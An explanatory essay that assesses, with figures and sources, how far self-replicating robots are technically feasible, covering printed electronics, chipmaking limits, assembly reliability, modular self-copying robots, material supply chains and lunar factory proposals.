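The MIT laboratory accidentally discovered a way to print an active component, according to MIT (2024). The researchers were printing magnetic coils from copper-filled plastic when they noticed that a large current sharply increased the material's resistance, which returned to normal soon after the current stopped. Hackaday's *MIT Demonstrates Fully 3D Printed Active Electronic Components* (2025) identifies the filament as Electrifi, the brand that had overheated in the Carleton motor.

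The likely explanation is that the plastic expands as it warms and pulls the copper particles apart, breaking many of the paths current can follow. The effect begins at about 40 °C and reverses on cooling, provided the plastic does not melt. The researchers also suspect a change in the plastic's crystal structure. They say this explanation is incomplete, because plastics filled with carbon, carbon nanotubes or graphene did not behave the same way.

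The printer makes a switch by laying down two thin traces that cross. Current in the control trace heats the crossing, which raises the resistance of the signal trace and nearly cuts off its current. When the control current stops, the crossing cools and the signal passes again. The switch performs the same function as a transistor, the electrically controlled switch used in computers. The team combined several of these switches into NOT, AND and OR gates, which are enough in principle to build any digital circuit.

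Such a computer would be too slow to be practical. Hackaday puts the switching time at seconds, compared with nanoseconds for a semiconductor. A calculation that needs a thousand consecutive switchings would take a silicon chip about a microsecond and the printed circuit at least a quarter of an hour. The printed switches are also a few hundred micrometres across, whereas MIT gives a few nanometres for advanced transistors. If each switch occupied a square 0.3 mm wide, ten billion of them, a plausible number for a modern processor, would cover 900 square metres.

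A reader who commented on Hackaday's article calculated from the paper's figures that a switch seems to use more power than it can control. If so, one gate could not reliably drive the next, and a long chain would need amplifiers that the printer cannot make. This is one reader's estimate, but it is consistent with a device that works by heating itself.

The switches showed no deterioration after 4,000 cycles, and MIT suggests that they could turn a motor on and off or regulate its speed. A fan or a pump could tolerate their delay of several seconds, but a robot's arm could not. Cañada and Velásquez-García say that the devices do not compete with semiconductor circuits, and propose them as a way to put basic control into printed objects far from any electronics factory. There is good evidence that the switches can serve that purpose.

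### Why no printer can make a processor

Other researchers have printed transistors from semiconducting inks, but a processor needs billions of very small, nearly identical ones. The Carleton group used a crude version of the process by which factories make transistors to make the coils for one of its flat "pancake" motors. The group covered a copper-coated board with a light-sensitive film, shone ultraviolet light through a patterned mask and washed away the exposed film. A chemical bath then etched away the bare copper and left tracks 1 mm wide.

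A chip factory repeats this kind of cycle dozens of times on one slice of silicon to make tracks tens of thousands of times narrower. Between exposures, it adds thin layers of metal and insulator, etches them, and implants other elements to change how parts of the silicon conduct. The sequence takes hundreds of steps, often more than a thousand, and each pattern must line up with those beneath it to within a few nanometres. Printers in the RepRap family place plastic to within about 0.1 mm, or 100,000 nanometres.

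Even with a finer nozzle, printing a modern chip would be too slow. Ellery and colleagues cite a process that sprays a narrow jet of ink droplets with a resolution of about 10 micrometres. That is roughly the width of the smallest features on the first commercial microprocessor, a 1971 chip with about 2,300 transistors. A far better printer that could place a thousand modern-sized transistors a second would still take nearly four months to place ten billion, with only one pass over each. Chip factories are fast because they use light to project a large part of the pattern at once.

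Silicon for chips also has to be very pure, typically with less than one unwanted atom per billion, because stray atoms change how it conducts. It must be a single crystal, with its atoms in one continuous pattern, whereas a printed ink usually dries into many separate grains. Factories make chips in clean rooms with heavily filtered air because a speck of dust too small to see can bridge several wires and ruin a chip.

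The most advanced chipmaking machines expose silicon to extreme ultraviolet light, which they produce by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines operate in a vacuum and use mirrors that are smooth almost to the atom. ASML, a Dutch company, has been the only commercial supplier of these machines, and it depends on hundreds of specialised suppliers. To make modern processors, a robot population would need to reproduce this industry, including the factories that purify the chemicals and polish the mirrors.

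### Getting by without a chip factory

Robots could avoid making chips for a while by using a large stock of them, which would need less new technology than any other solution. The invented robot contains 0.4 kilograms of chips, circuit boards and sensors, so 20 tonnes, about one truckload, would equip 50,000 robots and cost $140 million at the prices in that example. Chips keep for many years in dry storage and often outlast the machines around them, so robots could move them from a worn-out body into a new one. The stock would therefore limit how many robots could work at one time more than how many could ever be built. However, chips still fail, and someone has to choose the stock in advance, so a later design that needs a different part might be impossible to build.

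Salvage would draw on a much larger supply. A discarded smartphone has a processor, cameras, motion sensors, a radio and a battery that already work together. It lacks the power electronics to drive a robot's joint, but cordless tools, washing machines and electric bicycles have them. Robots would do better to reuse whole boards than to remove single chips, because removal can damage the chips and they would then need to be reconnected.

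The main difficulty is the variety of devices. A thousand discarded phones may include a hundred models, many of them locked to run only the manufacturer's software. Each model would need its own mounting, wiring and control program. Human technicians routinely repair and adapt such devices, and capable AI software might make the programming easy. But the supply still depends on human industry and would shrink once people stopped making new devices.

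A few central computers could run many robots, which would reduce the number of advanced chips needed, but each body would still need most of its simple chips. A central computer can decide which part to pick up next, but a small processor in the body would have to handle fast reactions, because a robot that is about to fall cannot always wait for a radio message. Such processors are much easier to make than the chips in a data centre, because they have larger features that factories can make with older equipment, but they are still far beyond what any printer can make. Robots bolted to a factory floor could manage with fewer electronics on board, since cables could carry power and signals straight to their motors.

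The remaining option is to accept primitive electronics. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes, and a workshop that can wind motor coils could probably make one. A relay can also carry enough current to run a motor. A vacuum tube controls a stream of electrons between metal electrodes inside an airless glass bulb. It can amplify a signal, so one tube can drive the next.

| Switch | Usual switching time | Usual size | Main drawback for a robot |
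|---|---|---|---|
| Printed copper-plastic trace | Seconds | A few tenths of a millimetre | Slow, and wastes power as heat |
| Relay | Milliseconds | Centimetres | Contacts wear out |
| Vacuum tube | Under a microsecond | Centimetres | Needs a vacuum and a constantly heated electrode |
| Transistor in a modern processor | Well under a nanosecond | Tens of nanometres | Needs a chip factory |

Relays and tubes can control some machine tools. In 1952 engineers at MIT demonstrated a milling machine that used them to follow instructions on punched tape. A factory of such machines could make parts from a fixed description, much like von Neumann's constructor. Recognising a dropped screw and picking it up requires far more computation. A small neural network of the kind that identifies objects in photographs performs around a billion multiplications per image. ENIAC, an American computer of the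 1940s with about 18,000 tubes, performed roughly 400 a second while drawing about 150 kilowatts, so it would need about a month to process one image.

Ellery has made the most detailed case for going back to vacuum tubes. His 2017 article, *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, proposes a self-replicating factory on the Moon that makes its own motors and electronics from local materials. The factory would build tubes from nickel, tungsten, glass and kovar, an alloy that expands at nearly the same rate as glass, so the seals do not crack when the tube heats up. Selenium would detect light, and motorised flywheels would store energy in place of batteries. Nickel would replace copper in the wiring, although it conducts only about a quarter as well.

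Ellery would use the tubes to form analogue neural networks rather than to rebuild ENIAC. In these networks, voltages represent quantities directly and each artificial neuron is a small circuit. An ordinary computer could train the network first, and the builders would then fix the result permanently in hardware. According to the article, doing the work of n perfect neurons takes a number of unreliable ones proportional to n × log n, so the overhead for each neuron only doubles when the network grows from a thousand neurons to a million. This makes breakdowns manageable in theory, but a machine with a million tubes would still be enormous, and teaching the robots anything new would mean changing the circuits.

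The Carleton group's actual hardware is much more modest. Ellery reports that a circuit of two analogue neurons steered a desktop rover around obstacles, but states that the group had not yet printed any electronics. The motors are further along. Because the Moon's rare-earth elements would be hard to extract, the group also built a motor without permanent magnets, using coils on both the rotor and the fixed part. According to Elaskri and Ellery, an open-sided fixed core of iron-filled PLA produced only 1.6 gauss, too little to turn the rotor. A closed ring of the same material raised this to 12 gauss, and the motor ran. Ellery and colleagues report that such a motor closed a small hinged panel through a printed gear. Its copper coils and steel shaft were not printed, and all the materials came from Earth.

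In 2017 Ellery estimated that a working prototype similar to RepRap, but able to make its own metal parts, motors and electronics, was six years away. Eight years later, Ellery and colleagues were still developing a printer that would combine plastic and metal printing with milling, and they listed sensors, gearing and computing electronics among the parts they had yet to integrate. The proposal is somewhat useful as a list of materials that could replace chips and rare-earth magnets where neither is available. On Earth, where billions of processors already exist, robots would have little reason to build computers from vacuum tubes until the usable chips ran out.

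## Assembling the parts into a working robot

Assembling a robot takes a lot of work even after every part has been printed or bought. People needed about 20 hours to assemble the first RepRap copy.

Many printed parts need cleaning first, as RepRap's did. The assembler then has to find each part, turn it the right way round, push it into place and fasten it with screws, clips or glue. Wires have to run from the controller to every motor and sensor, with enough slack for the joints to bend. The assembled robot needs calibration, for example to find which sensor reading corresponds to a straight elbow. Finally, the assembler has to test every joint under load.

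Any of these jobs can go wrong. A screw can cross-thread, and a plug can look fully inserted but make poor contact. Wires are especially hard for machines to handle because holding one end doesn't fix the position of the other, as it does with a rigid part such as a bracket.

Factories make assembly easier by delivering parts in trays or feeders, always in the same position. Von Neumann's imaginary machine had to catch its parts as they drifted past, which is much harder. According to *Machines making other machines* (2005), engineers at MIT worked on copying a machine from components that appear at random. Most of the robots described below picked up their parts at fixed points.

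### How small errors add up

Suppose that assembling a robot takes 100 steps, that each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, and that any failure leaves the robot unable to work. The chance that all 100 steps succeed is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So only about 37 percent of the robots would work. Longer assembly jobs need much more reliable steps:

| Success rate of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
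|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The hypothetical robot with the printed frame has 240 parts. Even if each part took only one step to fit, and each step succeeded 99 percent of the time, about 9 percent of the assembled robots would work. Failure rates this high could stop a population from growing. If each robot attempted two copies before it wore out, even a 37 percent success rate would give an average of 0.73 working copies per robot.

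This calculation assumes that failures are independent, which they often are not. A bent gripper might spoil every robot until someone repairs the gripper, while a well-adjusted one might build hundreds in a row without a fault. The calculation also leaves out error correction, which can greatly increase the share of robots that work. Suppose the assembler checks every step and repeats any that failed. If the check never misses a failure and the second attempt is as reliable as the first, only one step in 10,000 fails permanently, and 99 percent of the robots work. If the check misses one failure in ten, about 90 percent work. Repeating a step also cannot fix some failures, such as a snapped clip or a part glued on crooked.

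Testing in stages also saves work. A workshop that tested only finished robots and scrapped the failures would carry out about 273 steps for every working robot. If it built each robot from ten sub-assemblies of ten steps each and tested these separately, it would need about 111 steps to get ten good sub-assemblies, plus the steps to join them.

### Printing a robot in one piece

Designers can avoid most assembly errors by printing the robot as a single object, but early printed robots needed a lot of manual work. The review *Toward Growing Robots* describes a project by the roboticists Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack in which a computer evolved designs for machines that could move, and a commercial 3-D printer made the bodies. People then assembled the components by hand, added motors and programmed the machines.

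A six-legged robot from the University of California San Diego needs far less assembly. According to UC San Diego's *These Electronics-free Robots Can Walk Right Off the 3D-Printer*, a desktop printer makes the whole robot, including its artificial muscles and control system, from one soft material for about $20. It then needs only a cartridge of compressed gas or a connection to an air supply.

The robot that Zhai, Yan and colleagues built has no electronics. *Monolithic Desktop Digital Fabrication of Autonomous Walking Robots* explains that a printed valve turns a steady supply of air into a repeating cycle of pulses. The pulses go alternately to two sets of three legs, so three legs push while the other three move. UC San Diego compares this to the mechanism that drove a steam locomotive. In the laboratory, the robots ran for three days without a break on a constant air supply. With a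 gas cartridge, they also walked outdoors on turf and sand.

This design avoids motors, wires and chips, the parts that are hardest to print. But without a computer or sensors, the robot can only repeat its walking cycle in a straight line, and it cannot pick up objects. The researchers were exploring ways to add grippers, but as built, the robot could not assemble anything, let alone a copy of itself. The paper describes production "with no human intervention", which is fair for the body, but people still have to supply the filament and the compressed gas.

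Printing in one piece also moves some of the risk from assembly to printing. One bad layer in a valve could ruin the robot, and nobody could replace the valve. This may still be worthwhile, because a printer repeats one simple action many times, while an assembler has to perform many different ones. However, printing in one piece is not an option for a robot that needs strong arms, cameras and a processor.

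### Building from ready-made modules

The other way to make assembly easier is to build robots from a few types of standard module. Each module comes wired and tested, so the machine that joins them has many fewer steps to get right.

*Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015) describes a "mother robot", an industrial arm that used a gripper and a hot-glue nozzle to build small robots from two types of cube. One was a plain wooden block. The other, 6 cm across, contained a battery, a small controller, a radio link and a motor that turned one of its faces.

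A list of instructions, which the researchers called a genome, specified up to five cubes, where to glue each one and how the motors should move. The arm built the robot and carried it to a test area, where a camera measured how far it travelled in a few seconds. Software kept the fastest designs unchanged, altered or combined others, and sent the next ten to the arm. The arm built 500 small robots in five experiments. In one experiment, the average speed of the best three rose from 2.8 to 6.7 centimetres a second over ten generations.

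About 96 percent of the builds succeeded. The arm followed a fixed sequence of movements, so the team arranged the workspace to stop small position errors from adding up. Each time the arm rotated one of the motorised cubes, it put the cube down in a cardboard frame with a springy edge that pushed it back to the centre. The software also rejected designs that would be too heavy for the gripper or would topple over during construction. *The trade-off between morphology and control in the co-optimized design of robots*, a later study with the same type of arm, explains that an automatic assembler needs restrictions because even two cubes can fit together in an almost infinite number of ways.

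A success rate of 96 percent is good, but these robots were very simple. If a typical one had three cubes, the arm attached each cube correctly about 98.6 percent of the time. At that rate, it would correctly assemble only about a quarter of robots with 100 cubes. People took the robots apart after the tests and cleaned off the glue, and in the last experiment they held unstable robots upright while the arm worked.

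The mother robot automated assembly but did not replicate itself. The robots it made in its 500 builds could shuffle across a floor but could not build anything.

### Cubes that copy themselves

Ten years earlier, researchers at Cornell University had built robots that could make copies of themselves. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and colleagues, 2005) describes these robots, which were made from identical cubes about the size of a fist. A diagonal cut divides each cube into two halves that swivel against each other. Each cube contains a motor, electromagnets and a small processor, according to Science News Explores' *Machine Copy*. A stack of four cubes could build a second stack from loose ones by swivelling its cubes and using the magnets on their faces.

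The Engineer's *Replicating robots* notes that every cube held the complete program for copying, so nobody had to program the new robot. The blogger pmokeefe (2005), in *Robotics*, reproduced a caption from the paper that puts the copying time at about two and a half minutes. People intervened only to replace the cubes at two feeding points.

The robots did nothing useful except copy themselves, and they drew their power through contacts in the table. Lipson, who led the laboratory, told The Engineer that self-replication is a continuum rather than an all-or-nothing property. That description suits these robots, which passed on both their structure and their program but made none of their own parts. If every robot made a copy every two and a half minutes, one robot would become nearly 17 million within an hour, but people would have to supply 67 million cubes.

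### The MIT assembler robots

The Cornell cubes were easy to join because each one was a complete small robot. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022), a paper from MIT, argues that this made them difficult to produce in large numbers because the complexity of a single module "can be prohibitive to scaling". The MIT group therefore divided the functions among several simpler modules.

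The basic unit, called a voxel, is an open frame about 10 cm across that weighs 65 grams. Its faces are circuit boards. Magnets at the corners hold neighbouring voxels together, and spring contacts pass power and data between them. Other modules provide a battery and controller, an elbow, a wrist or a gripper. Together, the modules form a robot that crawls like an inchworm over a lattice of voxels and can add more voxels to extend the lattice.

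The team built the modules and an assembler robot in hardware, but demonstrated self-replication and the construction of large structures by groups of robots only in a computer simulation. The simulated robot had to build its copy upwards from a gripper already attached to the lattice, because the magnets would have held down a copy built flat and kept the robot from lifting it upright.

The researchers wanted robots that copy themselves because a single robot becomes very slow on a large job. Suppose it builds a solid cube, carrying one voxel at a time from a fixed pickup point. Doubling the length of the cube's sides means eight times as many voxels, each of which travels about twice as far, so the job takes 16 times as long. If L is the length of a side in voxels, the construction time grows as follows:

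- One small robot: time ∝ L⁴
- A number of small robots that increases in proportion to L: time ∝ L³
- A mixture of small robots and larger ones that carry whole blocks of voxels: time ∝ L²

With the mixed group, doubling the length only quadruples the time. The planning software therefore compares whether each robot should work on the structure, build another robot of the same size, or build a larger one. It searches for the combination that finishes soonest. In the simulations, the best groups placed between 9 and 80 percent more material per unit of robot than a single assembler did. These results assume that robots move in step and always find voxels at the pickup points. They are good evidence that copying would be worthwhile on a large construction job if it worked, but the simulations did not test whether robots can copy themselves.

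Two years later, some of the same researchers made a copy in hardware. Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld (2024), in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, report that the magnetic joints of the 2022 robots were too weak for self-replication. They replaced them with solder joints that small heaters on the circuit boards could melt and reset. Each joint took about six minutes.

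The robot consisted of eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. A person fed modules in one at a time, and the robot stacked them into a second robot. The seven joints would account for about 42 minutes of the work. Magnets and raised features on the modules corrected small placement errors. Near the end, the first robot could no longer reach the next position, so the unfinished robot bent to bring it closer.

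The two robots then worked together to build a short beam that visibly sagged under the weight of one of them. Smith and colleagues do not report that the second robot built a third. In their tests, a robot walking back and forth over the voxels had a failure rate of 7.1 percent, mainly because it could not detect failed steps. If that rate applies to each step, the robot would get through ten steps in a row slightly less than half the time. A switch in the foot might fix this by letting the robot detect and repeat a failed step.

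### Robot metabolism

A group at Columbia University that includes Lipson has taken a different approach, in which robots grow by absorbing parts from their surroundings. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024, revised July 2025) sets two conditions. The robot must grow through its own abilities, with physical help only from robots made of the same components. It can receive only energy, robots and robot parts from outside.

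The Truss Link module is a motorised bar that weighs 280 grams and extends from 28 to 43 cm. Each end has a magnetic ball that turns freely in its holder, so bars can join at almost any angle without precise alignment. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards.

The main experiment began with six separate bars on a carpeted slope. Three formed a triangle and three formed a star, and the two shapes joined into a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick.

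This extra bar raised the robot's speed down a 10-degree slope by 66.5 percent, from about 11 to about 18 centimetres a minute. With the stick, the robot covered about 26 percent less ground in each walking cycle, but a cycle took 16 seconds instead of 36. These figures leave out periods when a robot got stuck. The robot with the stick was also much less consistent and often turned away from its intended path. The experiment shows that a robot can become faster by adding a part it finds, but the exact percentage applies only to this shape, slope and way of walking.

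A person controlled the bars from a keyboard in every physical experiment. The two conditions rule out physical help from outside, but they allow a person to make all the decisions. Folding the diamond into a tetrahedron was still difficult. Over 37 attempts, the team moved the obstacle and flattened the carpet while the operator learned to control the robot. The robot first succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last change. A finished robot could make the job easier by reaching down through a slot and lifting the flat bars into shape. With the final setup for this assisted method, the team formed three tetrahedrons in ten attempts.

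Wyder and colleagues also simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes in which the bars moved at random. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 percent of runs, partly because the starting positions favoured it, but the tetrahedron never appeared. They argue that it would have appeared with enough runs, since a human operator had formed it, and that the bars could therefore grow even if they acted randomly. This argument is weak because the operator's success shows that the shape is possible, but not how long random movement would take to produce it.

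The most practical result is that the robot can replace its own bars. When a bar's battery runs low, the bar contracts and releases its magnets, so it drops off the robot. In one test, the researchers triggered this response in the walking stick after the robot had attached itself to a spare bar. The old stick rolled away down the slope, and the robot toppled over twice to get into position, then picked up the spare and carried on. Replacing a whole bar is much easier for the robot than diagnosing or repairing a fault inside it.

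### The case for using few types of module

Wyder and colleagues believe that robots can adapt their bodies without a fixed limit only if they are built from a few kinds of simple modules. They draw on biology, where about 20 amino acids combine into the proteins of millions of species. They also expect robots to become too numerous and complex for human engineers to maintain, so robots will need to maintain themselves.

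The engineering case for building robots from identical modules is strong even without the comparison to biology. A robot that uses one type of module needs to learn only a few assembly movements, and any spare can replace any module. A factory can make and test the same unit in large numbers. When a robot breaks down, its working modules can go into other robots, whereas most parts of an ordinary robot fit only that model.

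The obvious objection, a version of Requicha's question about where the components come from, is that the difficulty has moved from joining the modules to making them. In the Cornell, MIT and Columbia experiments, people had made all the modules beforehand, including the motors and electronics. The MIT team bought its motors and ordered circuit boards from a manufacturer, though it printed some of the plastic parts of the joints. A Truss Link contains two motors, batteries and a controller with a radio. Its materials cost more than $200, so the seven-bar robot contains over $1,400 of parts.

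The comparison with amino acids also fails because no robot makes Truss Links, whereas plants and many bacteria make all their amino acids from simple chemicals. Even animals that get amino acids from food depend on organisms that can make them. Robots could keep some of their number working for longer by taking bars from each other, but this would not increase the total number of bars, which falls whenever one breaks.

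Modules also have a mechanical drawback, because every joint between them is a possible weak point. Smith and colleagues tested the plain plastic voxels that their robots use as building material. A single voxel withstood a pull of about 211 newtons, but two joined together separated at about 83 newtons. Truss Links have a similar problem. Adding bars increases a structure's weight faster than the holding force of its magnets, so structures with more than four bar ends meeting at one point are more likely to fall apart. A robot built from standard modules will usually be weaker or heavier than one designed for a single job.

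Wyder and colleagues acknowledge that their bars are neither cheap nor suited to mass production, and think companies will invest in better ones only after researchers have shown a clear way to make a profit. For a workshop that has to make its own modules, dividing the functions among different types, as the MIT group did, looks more promising. Smith and colleagues' building voxels contain no electronics, and people can cut the faces from sheet plastic or aluminium, or buy them for less than 30 cents each in batches of 250. A robot workshop could plausibly learn to make these frames, but the elbows, wrists and grippers would still need motors and controllers from outside.

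## Getting raw materials and turning them into feedstock

A RepRap can print its own brackets, but it still needs filament. Before a printer can use a material, someone has to dig it up or grow it, purify it, blend it to the right composition and shape it to fit the machine. Metal and plastic take different routes from source to printer.

### A kilogram of steel powder

Stainless steel powder is a common material for laser 3-D printers. Most of it is iron, which miners dig up as iron oxide mixed with rock. Rich ore is about 62 percent iron, so a kilogram of iron takes about 1.6 kilograms of ore. Machines crush the ore. If the ore is low in iron, they also grind it fine and pull out the iron-bearing grains with magnets.

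The next step is to remove the oxygen. In a blast furnace, hot coke (baked coal) produces carbon monoxide, which carries the oxygen away, while limestone combines with the leftover rock to form liquid slag. The iron runs out at around 1,500 °C and contains about 4 percent carbon, which makes it brittle. A second furnace blows in oxygen to burn off most of the carbon. A modern blast furnace is tens of metres tall and runs continuously for years. A small plant is possible, since smiths used to make iron in clay furnaces no taller than a person, but this method produces a spongy lump full of slag that takes hours of hammering to clean.

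Besides iron, a typical stainless steel for printing contains about 17 percent chromium, 12 percent nickel and 2 or 3 percent molybdenum, so the kilogram of powder depends on several kinds of ore, each with its own refining process. Steelmakers melt the metals together and test samples, because small errors in the mixture change the steel's strength and resistance to rust.

Finally, a powder plant melts the alloy again, lets it fall in a thin stream and breaks it into droplets with jets of argon or nitrogen. The droplets solidify into tiny balls as they fall. Metal printers that use lasers usually take grains between about 15 and 45 micrometres across, so the plant sieves the powder and remelts or sells grains of other sizes. The gas comes from another plant, which cools air until it turns liquid.

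### A kilogram of plastic filament

PLA usually starts as a crop such as maize. A mill separates the starch, enzymes break it down into sugar, and bacteria ferment the sugar into lactic acid. A chemical plant purifies the acid, converts it into small ring-shaped molecules and uses a catalyst to open the rings and link them into long chains. The conversion releases water, so a kilogram of plastic takes at least 1.25 kilograms of sugar. These steps need temperatures of only about 200 °C, whereas some ingredients of ABS, the oil-based alternative, are made in furnaces at more than 800 °C. However, making PLA requires clean fermentation tanks, vacuum equipment and careful purification.

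Turning plastic pellets into filament is much easier. A screw pushes dried pellets through a heated barrel and out of a small hole, and rollers pull the soft thread to the right thickness, commonly 1.75 mm. Some hobbyists do this with a desktop machine. The thickness has to stay within a few hundredths of a millimetre, or the printer will lay down too much plastic in some places and too little in others.

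A printer does not refine raw materials because it changes a material's shape but barely changes its composition. A laser-based 3-D printer loaded with iron ore would at best produce a brittle lump of iron oxide, since melting the ore does not remove the oxygen. The printer could help to build a refinery by making pipe fittings or moulds, but the refinery would still need furnace linings that withstand molten metal, pumps that withstand acid, and a supply of coke, gas and catalysts.

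### Where robots on Earth could get material

Robots on Earth could start partway along either chain instead of from ore, and the work left for them would depend on where they started.

| Source | Work before printing | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bought filament or powder | Unpack it and keep it dry | Someone has to make and sell it |
| Scrap metal and used plastic | Sort, clean, melt, test, then form into filament or powder | Unknown mixtures and contamination |
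| Salvaged machines | Take apart, test and adapt the parts | Many different models, and a finite stock |
| Ore, oil or crops | The whole chain | Needs an industry |

Buying feedstock is by far the simplest option for a robot workshop that has money and can receive deliveries, but people still have to do all the refining.

Used plastic is plentiful but mixed. Different plastics melt at different temperatures and mostly do not blend, so a little of the wrong one can block a nozzle or leave weak spots in a part. Repeated melting also gradually weakens plastic by shortening its polymer chains. A workshop's own failed prints and worn-out robots would make the best scrap, because their composition would be known. Recycling them could keep a population of robots supplied with plastic for a while, but a growing population would need more from outside.

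Scrap steel has a similar problem with copper. When a shredder breaks up a car, pieces of wiring and motor winding get mixed with the steel, and ordinary refining cannot remove the copper once everything has melted together. Too much copper makes steel crack during hot rolling. Steelmakers deal with this by sorting the scrap better or diluting it with new iron from ore. Robots could take the time to pull out every wire before melting the scrap, which might be one job where cheap robot labour does better than the existing industry.

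The robots would not soon run short of steel. A scrapped car contains nearly a tonne of iron and steel, equal by weight to about 50 of the 17-kilogram frames in the invented robot described earlier, and the world has more than a billion motor vehicles. The robots would run short of good bearings, strong magnets and matching chips much sooner. A salvaged motor is more useful to a robot than the copper and steel in it, so robots would do best to remove the working parts first and melt only what was left.

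Ore avoids the limits on salvage because it is abundant and each deposit has a fairly uniform composition. But the robots would have to build and run mines, furnaces and chemical plants before they could make good powder from it. They would probably do best to rely on scrap while building them. No published design works through that transition on Earth in as much detail as the designs for space, where engineers have had a strong reason to do without suppliers because everything from Earth has to be launched by rocket.

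### NASA's lunar factory

The best-known design came from a 1980 summer study by NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education. In its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), the replication team proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" on the Moon that would use lunar soil and sunlight to build copies of itself. The team expected self-replicating machines on Earth to develop alongside ordinary industry for some time, under the usual economic limits, and thought the case for them was stronger in space.

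In the factory Freitas and Merkle describe, mining robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the site and tip it into hoppers. The chemical section separates the minerals with electric fields and dissolves them in hydrofluoric acid to recover the elements one by one. In the fabrication section, a robot makes moulds, furnaces pour metal or molten basalt into them, and lasers trim the parts that need to be accurate. The design predates commercial 3-D printing. The assembly section fits the parts together and tests them. Paving robots melt the ground into slabs for the factory to stand on, and a roof of solar cells supplies the power. Radio beacons guide the outdoor robots, and a central computer controls the whole factory.

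The seed would cover a circle 120 metres across and take a year to set up, then make 100 tonnes of its own components every year after that. Freitas and Zachary (1981) explain that the team assumed the one-year replication time and the 100-tonne mass as trial values. The mass was close to what four Apollo missions could have landed, it fell within the range of earlier estimates, and NASA's former administrator had used it in public. The design was rough enough that their estimate of the seed's power ran from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts.

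Making the design much smaller was also physically impractical, because chemical processing is harder to miniaturise than printing a bracket. Freitas and Zachary cite an estimate that an acid plant of this kind cannot usefully shrink below about a tonne, and the design had two of 1.25 tonnes each.

### Measuring closure for each element

To check whether the factory could get enough of every element, Freitas and Zachary defined an extraction ratio, the mass of soil the factory must process to obtain that element for one kilogram of new machinery:

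extraction ratio = element's share of the machine ÷ (element's share of the soil × fraction recovered)

Suppose iron makes up 30 percent of the machine and 10 percent of the soil, and the plant recovers 60 percent of the iron in the soil. The ratio is 0.3 ÷ (0.1 × 0.6) = 5, so the factory needs 5 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machine. Suppose the machine also needs 0.1 percent copper, the soil contains only 10 parts per million, and the plant recovers half. The ratio for copper is 200, or 200 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machine. If the plant can extract all the elements from the same soil in turn, the highest ratio determines how much soil the plant must process.

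In this invented case, if 5 kilograms of soil supplies enough of every material except copper, a factory that processes 5 kilograms has 99.9 percent closure by mass. Getting the last 0.1 percent requires digging up and treating 40 times as much soil. A designer can import the copper or redesign the machine to do without it. The 1980 team chose redesign and, according to Freitas and Merkle, reached full closure of materials in theory, largely by removing the need for many exotic elements.

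A factory with the right elements may still be unable to make the right parts. Making a missing part can add new parts to the list of those the factory must make. For example, a workshop that makes its own ball bearings needs a grinding machine, which has parts of its own. Freitas and Zachary note that the list stays finite only if each part adds, on average, less than one new part. If the average is 0.5, a list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000. At 0.9 it grows to 10,000, and at 1 it grows without limit. They give no measured value for a real factory, and conclude that the smallest possible self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown". The factory must also make enough of each part, and make it fast enough.

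The report proposed testing this in four stages. Engineers would first build a system that copies itself from supplied parts and subassemblies, then one that also makes a useful product, then one that needs only feedstock, and finally one that starts from raw materials. More than forty years later, module-joining robots have partly achieved the first stage.

### Starting with cruder machines

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) proposed to avoid launching 100 tonnes by starting with a set of machines that cannot copy itself. This set would build a cruder second generation out of poor lunar metal, and each later generation would improve on the last, somewhat as human industry advanced from the 1700s on. People on Earth would steer the robots at first and supply all the know-how.

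The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes. Its eight printers make up only about a quarter of this, less than the metal refinery and the two chemical plants together. In the model's rough lunar version of the feedstock chain, the refinery turns 20 kilograms of soil an hour into 3.15 kilograms of metal, a ratio of about 6.3 to 1. Each kilogram of plastic takes 10 kilograms of material from the icy ground near the poles, which contains the necessary carbon and hydrogen. Metal and plastic output together comes to just over 4 kilograms an hour, about as much as the eight printers are supposed to use.

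Early lunar parts would have to be thicker to make up for bad alloys, so the second generation weighs 2.5 times as much as an equivalent built on Earth. The plan then raises the quality of the machines and the local share of electronics together:

| Generation | Mass compared with an Earth-built equivalent | Electronics made on the Moon | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | None | Makes gases, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells |
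| 2 | 2.5 times | Almost none | Adds plastics, rubbers and a few simple components |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 90% | Builds circuit boards but imports the chips |
| 4 | Same | 95% | Builds chipmaking machines |
| 5 | Same | 99% | Makes its own chips |
| 6 | Same | 100% | Makes everything |

In the slower version of the plan, people land 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years and end up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. In the faster version, they land 41 tonnes and end up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots.

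These results come from a spreadsheet, and Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough. The main version assumes that each printer lays down 0.5 kilograms an hour, but commercial machines of the time printed only 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds, a generation could need up to ten years to build the next, while breakdowns and the wages of the people steering the robots added up. Metzger's team proposes printing moulds and casting most parts in metal, much as the 1980 factory would have done. If the robots assemble machines three times more slowly than planned, the launch mass doubles to about 83 tonnes, unless the schedule is extended by six to eight years. The plan leaves out the cost of developing the technology.

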